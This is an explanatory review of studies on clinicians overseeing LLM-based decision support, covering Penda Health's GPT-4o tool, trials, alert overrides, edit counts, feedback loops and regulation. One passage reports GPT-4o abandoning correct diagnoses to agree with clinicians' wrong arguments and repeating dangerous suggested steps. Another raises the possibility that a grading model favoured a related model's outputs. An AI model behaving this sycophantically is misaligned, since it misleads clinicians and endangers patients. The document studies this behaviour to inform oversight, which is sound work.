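In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Officers then had to press a button to get advice, and did so in 46.8% of all visits. The researchers recruited 30 Kenyan physicians as reviewers, trained them in a half-day workshop and had them practise on 30 records that four of the authors had already scored.

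The reviewers judged that the advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases and that 50 outputs (3.4%) contained hallucinations. Some hallucinations came from shorthand, such as "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition" but the model expanded to "female genital circumcision". The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 outputs (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

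The officers' own notes had many more problems. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 notes written before the AI gave advice. In 118 cases, the advice led the officer to reduce the risk. The article's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its results section reports 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. In another 362 cases, the tool gave helpful guidance and the officer carried on with the original plan.

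| Type of advice | Fully taken up | Partly taken up | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (115 cases) | 25 (22%) | 42 (37%) | 48 (42%) |
| Helpful advice about a risk in the officer's own notes (480 cases) | 67 (14%) | 51 (11%) | 362 (75%) |

Harmful advice therefore appeared in the final notes 58% of the time, and helpful advice about an existing risk only 25% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues report the second figure as 22% because they divide the 118 cases by all 547 notes with a safety concern. They conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

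That conclusion is doubtful, because much of the harmful advice may have required no action from the officer. The researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and leaves it in place after the tool responds. Reviewers will find the harmful advice in the final notes if the tool approved the prescription, or find that the officer ignored helpful advice if the tool flagged it as unnecessary. An officer who never read the output would produce both results.

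The 48 cases in which harmful advice had no effect don't show that officers recognised it as harmful, because across all visits officers made no change in response to the tool 62% of the time. The estimated catch rate of 42% measures how often harmful advice had no effect, and in some of those cases the officer probably wasn't paying attention to the tool.

The benefits outnumbered the harms. For every 1,000 visits in which officers used the tool, about 80 ended with lower-risk notes and about 46 with notes that contained some harmful advice. The true balance may be better, since some of the wrong treatments would have been in the notes even without the tool. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

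The count of 115 is uncertain. A single reviewer contributed ten of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were matters of judgment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, also report an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team checked 100 visits soon after the launch and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Penda's team probably applied a more lenient standard than the outside physicians, or the early visits were different.

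### A redesigned tool in 39,849 visits

The early audit also found many cases in which officers had ignored correct and useful advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version of AI Consult that runs automatically. It checks the notes whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and responds with a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell icon that the officer may open or ignore. Red brings up a message that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing.

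Korom and colleagues report that the timing of the check mattered a lot. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written field, which produced another red alert, and so on. The team also had to decide how serious a gap in the notes should be before it caused an interruption. A missing temperature or pulse still triggers a red alert, but the team relaxed the rule for missing history details because officers would have had to completely change how they took notes to satisfy it.

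The researchers then compared visits to officers who had the new version with visits to officers who did not. The study covered 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated the records for errors. The last column below is a rough calculation from the two before it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Approximate share of visits with an error, without and with AI |
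|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% and 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% and 48% |

Officers did better with the tool than their colleagues did without it, which meets one of the two standards for successful oversight. By these figures, the physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits where GPT-4o had checked the notes. The study didn't measure how well the model would have done alone, or how often officers followed it when it was wrong.

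The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The effect grew after an initial period when Penda was still adjusting the software and had not yet begun its campaign to get officers to use the tool. Later visits therefore had both better software and more support from managers. Korom and colleagues consider the model, the design and the support all necessary, but no group of officers received the new design without the support.

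Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model. When they had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, its ratings showed larger reductions in errors than the physicians' ratings did, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 rates notes more favorably when they follow a related model's suggestions. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

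### The randomised trial of 2025

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of whether the redesigned tool benefits patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff who didn't know which officers had the tool called the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription and death.

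Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though this result was not statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups saw their patients in different places. The clinic in Zimmerman, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the one in Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

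| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better within each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where more treatments fail. Comparing patients within the same clinic is therefore the right approach. In the real trial, the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution.

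The adjusted estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a much larger effect than they found. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

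The expert panel did rate the AI group's notes more highly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But they could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The more specific measures support this, as officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever or to start treatment for newly found high blood pressure.

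The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial of this size would probably miss a rare harm. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### How officers responded to severe alerts

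The trial's most useful evidence about oversight comes from 1,000 red alerts. For each alert, an expert panel judged the AI's advice, and then whether the officer had good reason to follow or disregard it.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

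The panel approved the advice in 92% of cases. Officers followed it completely in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and disregarded it in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases (28%).

At most 82 of the 716 unjustified responses were to alerts with neutral or unsafe advice. The remaining responses, at least 634, were to alerts whose advice the panel had approved, so officers mishandled at least 69% of the 918 alerts with good advice. They often did so by following it only partially. Even if every complete acceptance and every complete rejection had been unjustified, 289 of the 573 partial responses would have been unjustified too.

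Officers had to acknowledge each red alert before they could continue, so inattention to the screen is not the reason. Workload may be part of it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the team may see five or six patients an hour. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are rarely wrong. An officer can agree with the panel that a recommendation is safe and still decide it isn't worth the time.

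The 716 cases may also have been less serious than they sound. A red alert can mean that the officer forgot to record a pulse, and dismissing such an alert counts as an unjustified response but doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The panel judged each decision from the notes, which might not include a good reason for disregarding the advice. If seven in ten responses to severe alerts had put patients in real danger, more than 2.2% of treatments would probably have failed.

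Only 42 of the 1,000 items were unsafe, so even in the best case, an estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Reviewing red alerts also can't show what officers do when the tool wrongly shows green. To find that out, reviewers would have to search the visits without alerts for mistakes that the model missed. Those mistakes may matter most, because a green tick gives a busy officer a reason to move on.

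### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same clinics

Penda's officers showed signs of both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. In the 2024 records, some harmful advice reached the final notes, while officers did not act on 362 helpful warnings. In the trial, officers left most of the good advice in severe alerts wholly or partly unused.

An officer's tendency to keep the original plan can produce both patterns. The officer will accept the AI's approval of a wrong prescription because it feels like confirmation, but will resist a warning about another because acting on it takes time and may mean changing what they told the patient a minute ago. Researchers will call this habit automation bias or distrust, depending on whether they look only at the accepted errors or only at the rejected warnings.

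Distrust also played a part. Some of the tool's bad advice in 2024 ignored local conditions, recommending tests the clinics couldn't perform or drugs that weren't on their lists. In interviews for a parallel study cited by Agweyu and colleagues, officers said such advice made them lose confidence in the tool. Distrust is a poor safeguard, because an officer who has seen a few recommendations for unavailable scans, which are easy to reject and do little damage, may then dismiss a sound warning about a dose.

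When the tool works as intended, it can help a clinician catch a serious condition. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which looked like a cold. The tool displayed a yellow message that the boy's heart rate was raised, with a suggestion to listen to his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. The message was optional, so an officer who had learned to ignore yellow bells would not have seen it.

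Whether managers should encourage officers to follow the tool more or less depends on how much good and bad advice it gives. In the 2024 records, it gave about four helpful warnings about an existing risk for every harmful piece of advice. If officers had acted on 10 percentage points more of all its advice, they would have reduced the risk in 48 more cases and followed harmful advice in about 12 more. Among the red alerts in the trial, the ratio of approved to unsafe advice was about 22 to one. Relying too little on a tool like this was probably more harmful than relying on it too much, and Penda's campaign to raise uptake made sense. This conclusion would change if the harmful advice were much more dangerous than the risks the tool helped to remove, or if officers who had been told to trust the tool stopped reading critically.

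These clinics may not be typical. Penda introduced software reminders in 2019 and reports that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. It also audits its officers regularly. Clinics with less supervision might gain more from such a tool because they would have more errors to correct, or less because nobody would follow up on ignored alerts.

### Why edit counts do not measure safety

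Few organisations can pay physicians to reread 1,469 visits. Having software count how often clinicians change what the AI wrote is much cheaper. However, results from a children's emergency department show that a high count does not prove staff are checking, though a manager might assume it does.

In the trial mentioned earlier, doctors edited most of the AI-drafted discharge summaries but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. According to Yesil, the researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of them, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts. The trial mainly tested how well families understood the child's condition and care, and the two groups understood equally well.

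Despite the editing, the final documents still contained 20 unsupported additions and wrong expansions, about one for every three patients. The raters considered none of the remaining discrepancies seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-assisted records in the sample, serious errors could still occur in up to about 5% of such records.

The abbreviation errors resemble the one at Penda, where the model misread "FGC" as female genital circumcision in a patient with a cough. An officer in Nairobi who saw that comment would notice the error at once. In a discharge summary, a wrong expansion more often produces another ordinary medical phrase. It also replaces the abbreviation, so the reader no longer sees the letters that would prompt them to check.

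A single edit can also be hard to interpret. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the notes clinicians signed. In the passages they replaced, clinicians added words that express uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" may be correcting an overconfident draft or may just prefer cautious language, and a count of edits treats both the same.

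The pattern of these changes also differed between scribe products. Suppose a hospital finds that doctors edit one product's notes twice as often as another's. The first product may make more errors or write in a style that doctors dislike, or doctors may have stopped reading the second product's notes. The hospital can't tell which from the edit counts alone, and each problem would need a different remedy.

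At Penda, too, many changes were not improvements. Officers changed their notes after seeing the advice in 552 of the 1,469 visits, but the reviewers found that the change reduced a risk in only 118 of these (21%). In many of the others, there was no risk to reduce. Officers also made 13 changes on their own initiative that introduced a new risk.

A low edit count is just as ambiguous, because a doctor who signs a perfect draft unchanged has done nothing wrong. Edit counts can still help a hospital choose which drafts to compare with their signed versions. For example, notes that a doctor signed within seconds and without changes are a sensible place to start.

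### Whether AI use weakens unaided skill

All of these studies measured clinicians over a few months. Working with AI for several years could change what clinicians can do without it. This matters for oversight because a doctor who no longer recognises an illness unaided can't tell when the AI has missed it. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their report of the trial that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopy. Observational studies can show that unaided performance fell after clinicians started using AI, but it is harder to show that AI was the cause, since a hospital's workload, staff and patients may change over the same months.

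There is some experimental evidence of harm over very short periods. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI kept making some of its errors after they lost access to it. However, this shows people picking up a wrong rule, not slowly losing a skill they once had.

The available evidence from Penda suggests that clinical officers learned from the tool. During the 39,849-visit study, the share of visits in which the officer's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. A tool that comments on a clinician's own attempt may teach more than one that supplies an answer from the start, because the clinician still has to do the work and then receives a correction.

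The fall in alerts could also have more modest causes. Penda was adjusting the rules for red alerts early in the study, so the same notes might have triggered fewer alerts later. Officers may have learned to enter the temperature and pulse before leaving a field, which is good practice but doesn't make them better diagnosticians. The tool also stayed on throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how officers would have managed without it.

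The randomised trial made a better test possible, because officers were randomly assigned to spend those months with or without the tool. Penda could have switched it off for everyone for two weeks afterwards and had physicians rate the notes without knowing who had used it. More errors among the former users than among their colleagues would have been strong evidence of lost skill, while fewer would have shown that the alerts had taught them something that lasted.

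## What clinicians and developers learn from corrections and outcomes

Penda's officers triggered fewer red alerts over the months, possibly because they learned from them. Oversight could improve with use in two ways. Clinicians can find out when the system was wrong, from patients' outcomes or from other people, and adjust how much they rely on it. The hospital or developer can learn where the system fails from clinicians' edits, overrides and comments, and fix it. Either can happen without the other. Doctors may learn to ignore a faulty alert that the developer never fixes, or fixes only after they have stopped reading it.

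### Physicians who saw evidence against the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each of 60 patients, each physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100.

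The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both categories recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled "highly sensitive" | Labelled "low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
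|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the favourable label. They also credited a useless drug with a substantial benefit. Laypeople had behaved the same way in an earlier study by the same group. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

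With the effective drug, the wrong label would have harmed patients. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled "low sensitivity" than of the 30 others. Treating those ten would have produced about five more recoveries.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may have misjudged the drug because they looked only at that share and didn't consider how many patients recovered untreated. Following the AI also left them few untreated patients for comparison, only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment.

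That doesn't explain why they believed the labels, because treated patients recovered equally often in both categories. With so few patients, the drug could look better in one category to a single physician by chance, but chance would not favour the same category for most physicians.

The physicians gave their ratings only once, at the end, so the experiments can't show how much each physician's view changed. They also had no information about whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it was validated. Doctors in a clinic have much more information about each patient than a label, but they seldom learn the outcome within seconds, and some never learn it.

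### Being told that the AI was wrong

Clinicians should learn more easily from an explicit verdict after each case than from a series of recoveries. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave such verdicts to 68 clinicians (59 registered nurses and nine physicians). Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct, including the first four, and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

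The reviewers accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680). Reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about 25% of the time, by the formula given earlier. The true catch rate may be slightly below 50%, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Their trust fell by only about half a point between the first case and the last, although the system was wrong more than half the time. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. The 50% catch rate is an average over the whole series, so it doesn't show whether participants rejected more wrong advice toward the end.

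The effect may have been modest partly because the verdicts showed how often the AI failed but not how to recognise the next failure. A nurse who learns that the AI was wrong about a patient's chest pain is no better prepared to judge its advice on a rash. In the spacecraft experiment described earlier, one missed fault made people watch for the next, but those failures were all of the same kind. Clinicians would probably learn more from feedback that grouped errors by type, such as "this scribe often drops negations". Like isolated verdicts, general warnings before use don't show clinicians how to recognise an error.

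In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians developed their own sense of how to use AI systems by trying them out in practice, and described limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors.

### How a comment becomes a change in the system

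For a clinician's correction to improve the software, several people have to act in turn:

1. A clinician notices that an output is wrong and overrides or edits it.
2. The clinician picks a reason from a menu, types a comment or contacts the help desk.
3. Somebody reads the comment and decides whether it concerns one unusual patient or a fault in the system.
4. An analyst reproduces the fault and finds its cause.
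5. The hospital or developer changes the rule, prompt or model and tests the new version.
6. Staff monitor the new version and withdraw it if it performs worse.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends strict rules for the last two steps. Each update should have a version number, validation criteria chosen in advance, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. Clinicians should also hear about the repair, or they may keep ignoring output that has become reliable.

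The best evidence that comments can reveal faults comes from older software, the rule-based alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a record. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, had collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts, most of which staff had discovered through ordinary channels such as the help desk. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a student discovered five of the cases by chance while reviewing the reasons doctors had typed for overriding alerts.

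The group then searched such comments systematically. The resulting study, *Cranky comments*, reports that comments uncovered malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules. This was much more than the researchers had expected, and they consider it a lower bound. Extract Systems, a software company, gives the counts in its summary, *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*. Of 120 rules with comments, 62 were broken, 13 worked but could be improved, and 45 were fine. The 26% includes the 13 improvable rules, so broken rules alone made up about 22% of all active rules.

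Reading every comment takes time, so the researchers tested ways to rank the rules by how likely they were to be faulty. A simple statistical classifier did best. Of the 20 rules it ranked highest, 17 were faulty, compared with the 10 to 13 expected in a random choice of 20. Searching the comments for words from a list typical of irritated comments also worked well and took less technical effort. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented did worse than a random order, perhaps because many comments explain a decision about one patient rather than complain about the alert. Partners afterwards began to review the comments every day. More recently, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise such comments.

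When someone flags a faulty alert, the cause is often mundane. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment based on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, rather than the reason for the current admission. It also gave nurses no way to act on it directly. An analyst can correct a rule like this by changing the list it uses. Language models are harder to repair because no single line of code produces the error, and a new prompt that fixes one kind of output may make another worse.

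### Which errors the developer hears about

Clinicians rarely write useful comments when they override alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override" from a menu. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC". That leaves about one meaningful comment per 1,000 overrides, and most of these cited a special instruction or the patient's circumstances as the reason.

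The comment rate can be much higher for a single alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes one about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times and left 98 comments, or about one for every eight overrides. Some disagreed with the recommendation or said it disrupted their work, while others thought the decision belonged to a different physician. Researchers can get more detail by actively collecting feedback. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 208 AI summaries of patients' records, 75 of them negatively, and added comments to 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments into 11 types, including missing information and hallucinations.

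Some clinicians may stop commenting because their comments seem to have no effect. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many override reasons were that the alert was inaccurate, and that other users often can't see the reasons. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* asked whether doctors could record that a patient's blood pressure is always low, so that the sepsis alert would stop.

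An invented example shows how much gets lost. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, clinicians notice 40 of them, and they report a tenth of those. The developer hears about four. These four are not a fair sample, because clinicians notice absurd errors far more often than plausible ones:

| | Absurd errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the system | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Noticed by clinicians | 27 | 13 | 40 |
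| Reported to the developer (average) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Never noticed | 3 | 57 | 60 |

About two thirds of the reports concern absurd errors, although these make up only 30% of all errors. If the developer eliminates every absurd error, reports fall by about two thirds, from 4 to 1.3, but the number of errors that nobody notices falls only from 60 to 57. Judging the system by reports would therefore greatly overstate how much safer patients are.

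Clinicians' reports are least useful for finding missing outputs, because a doctor has no alert to complain about or override. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that malfunctions often persist for long periods, and that it is particularly difficult to detect when an alert has stopped appearing. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to the codes that a rule depends on, and accidental edits.

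A random sample avoids this bias. If the 100 errors occurred among 2,000 outputs, experts who checked 200 outputs at random and recognised every error they saw would find about ten, seven of them plausible. Hospitals need both methods because comments cost little to collect and quickly reveal a sudden, obvious fault, while an audit finds errors that clinicians overlook.

### When feedback makes the system worse

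Developers can also use clinicians' decisions directly to train or test the next version. The small model in the Seoul discharge-note study, for example, was trained on the hospital's own notes. Once doctors write such notes from AI drafts, any errors they miss stay in the notes, which the doctors have signed as correct. A model trained on the Penda records that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed would learn some of its predecessor's mistakes as good practice.

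Signed notes are also a poor standard for testing a system's accuracy. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch 40% of the errors. If they leave every correct draft alone, they change 2% of the drafts, and a developer who treats the signed version as correct will conclude that the system is 98% accurate. If doctors then become complacent and catch only 10% of the errors, the apparent accuracy rises to 99.5%, even though the system hasn't changed and more errors reach patients.

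Warnings have the opposite problem, because a doctor who acts on a correct one may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients are developing sepsis, and 40 of them are. Doctors treat these patients early, and 15 recover before they meet the criteria for a diagnosis. The record then shows 25 correct warnings and 75 false alarms, when the true figures were 40 and 60. A model retrained on this record would learn to classify patients like those 15 as safe, although they needed treatment. Developers can limit this problem by recording what clinicians did after each warning and having experts judge the warning by what was known at the time.

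A wrong output can produce data that seem to confirm it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians gave the effective drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive". At the published treatment rates, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with 48% of those labelled "low sensitivity". A developer who compared only these overall rates would conclude that the AI had classified patients correctly. To find the mistake, the developer would have to compare only the treated patients in each category, who recovered at the same rate.

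### How a clinician's mistake steers the model

Clinicians' input can do harm within a single conversation with a language model, without any retraining. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning added and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one; the other version omitted it and proposed some harmful next steps.

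Good reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain probably came from copying. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The effect varied widely. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its high reasoning setting.

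Penda's tool also used GPT-4o. The model's tendency to agree with clinicians may help explain why some of the tool's harmful advice endorsed officers' mistakes.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Experts had graded each harmful step by how badly it could hurt a patient, and the researchers ran every case 20 times. On average, 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the figure for potentially fatal steps to 5.3% and retained 73.1% of the helpful steps. That drop overstates the filter's advantage over ordinary use, because a doctor who asks once sees fewer harmful steps than appear across all 20 answers.

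A simpler remedy is for clinicians to say when they are unsure. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning restored the lost accuracy in all three models tested, and the models still benefited from good reasoning. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Arguing with a model is an unreliable way to check its answer. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. It also accepted the right diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, so its agreement is almost no evidence of who is right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they corrected their own mistakes in only 26% to 28% of cases. Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors using a compliant model get its list of diagnoses before they enter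 their own ideas.

The paper traces this compliance partly to post-training, which developers have optimised for consumers. In this stage, they shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Training models on clinicians' approval ratings could make the compliance worse. If doctors approve answers that agree with them, developers will reward agreement even where the doctor was wrong.

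### Who is responsible after launch

All of this depends on someone collecting feedback once a system is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering every stage from initial design to maintenance after launch.

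Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. Articles about a new system often cover its development and first results, so a hospital may have had a monitoring group that nobody wrote about. Twelve studies are also a small sample. But Evans (2026) found the same gap in 32 publications giving guidance on developing and evaluating decision support that learns from data. None suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after a product reaches the market, and nine made no recommendation about involving them at any stage.

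*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* offers a more detailed checklist for Britain's National Health Service. It draws on problems in earlier deployments, including uncertainty about whom to contact when a clinician and the AI disagree, and few criteria for switching a system off. The checklist therefore includes an escalation route, training for each role, tests in the local workflow and a monitoring plan before launch. When the researchers applied it retrospectively to two deployments, the paperwork on data protection and procurement was relatively complete, but staff preparation, local validation, and the rules for monitoring and stopping the system were less complete.

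## How laws, professional rules and liability assign the task of oversight

Somebody has to answer for harm from a clinical AI system, even if nobody monitors it after launch. In an April 2024 policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, assigned that duty to the physician. Ashoo quotes the policy's central sentence, which says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The policy says physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached a recommendation, but they must still interpret the output and justify their decisions.

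This rule protects patients only if physicians can recognise wrong output. Ashoo considers it reasonable for 2024 because doctors have always been responsible for decisions they base on tests and guidelines. But he questions whether they can still verify what AI tells them. Ashoo cites a simulation, published in September 2026, in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course also missed planted errors, as described earlier.

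Accountability can make doctors try harder, but it can't help a doctor who doesn't know the right treatment and has no time to look it up. If clinicians don't catch more errors when more is at stake for the patient, the threat of a penalty may not help much either. Asking the model to justify its answer doesn't solve the problem because, as Ashoo points out, the model also generates the justification, which can be plausible without showing how the model reached its answer.

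### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates oversight in more detail through its AI Act, which places the main oversight duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment of the product. An AI scribe that isn't a medical device would not be high-risk under this rule. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's high-risk rules and weakened its duty to educate staff about AI.

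| Provision | Duty | Works only if | Start date for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Developers design systems that people can oversee effectively | Clinicians who know a system's limits act on that knowledge | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, duties of deployers | Hospitals assign oversight to competent, trained people and monitor the system | Trained people can spot wrong outputs in the time they have | 2 August 2028 |
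| Article 4, AI literacy | Developers and hospitals take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Clinicians who understand AI catch more of its errors | Already applies |

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

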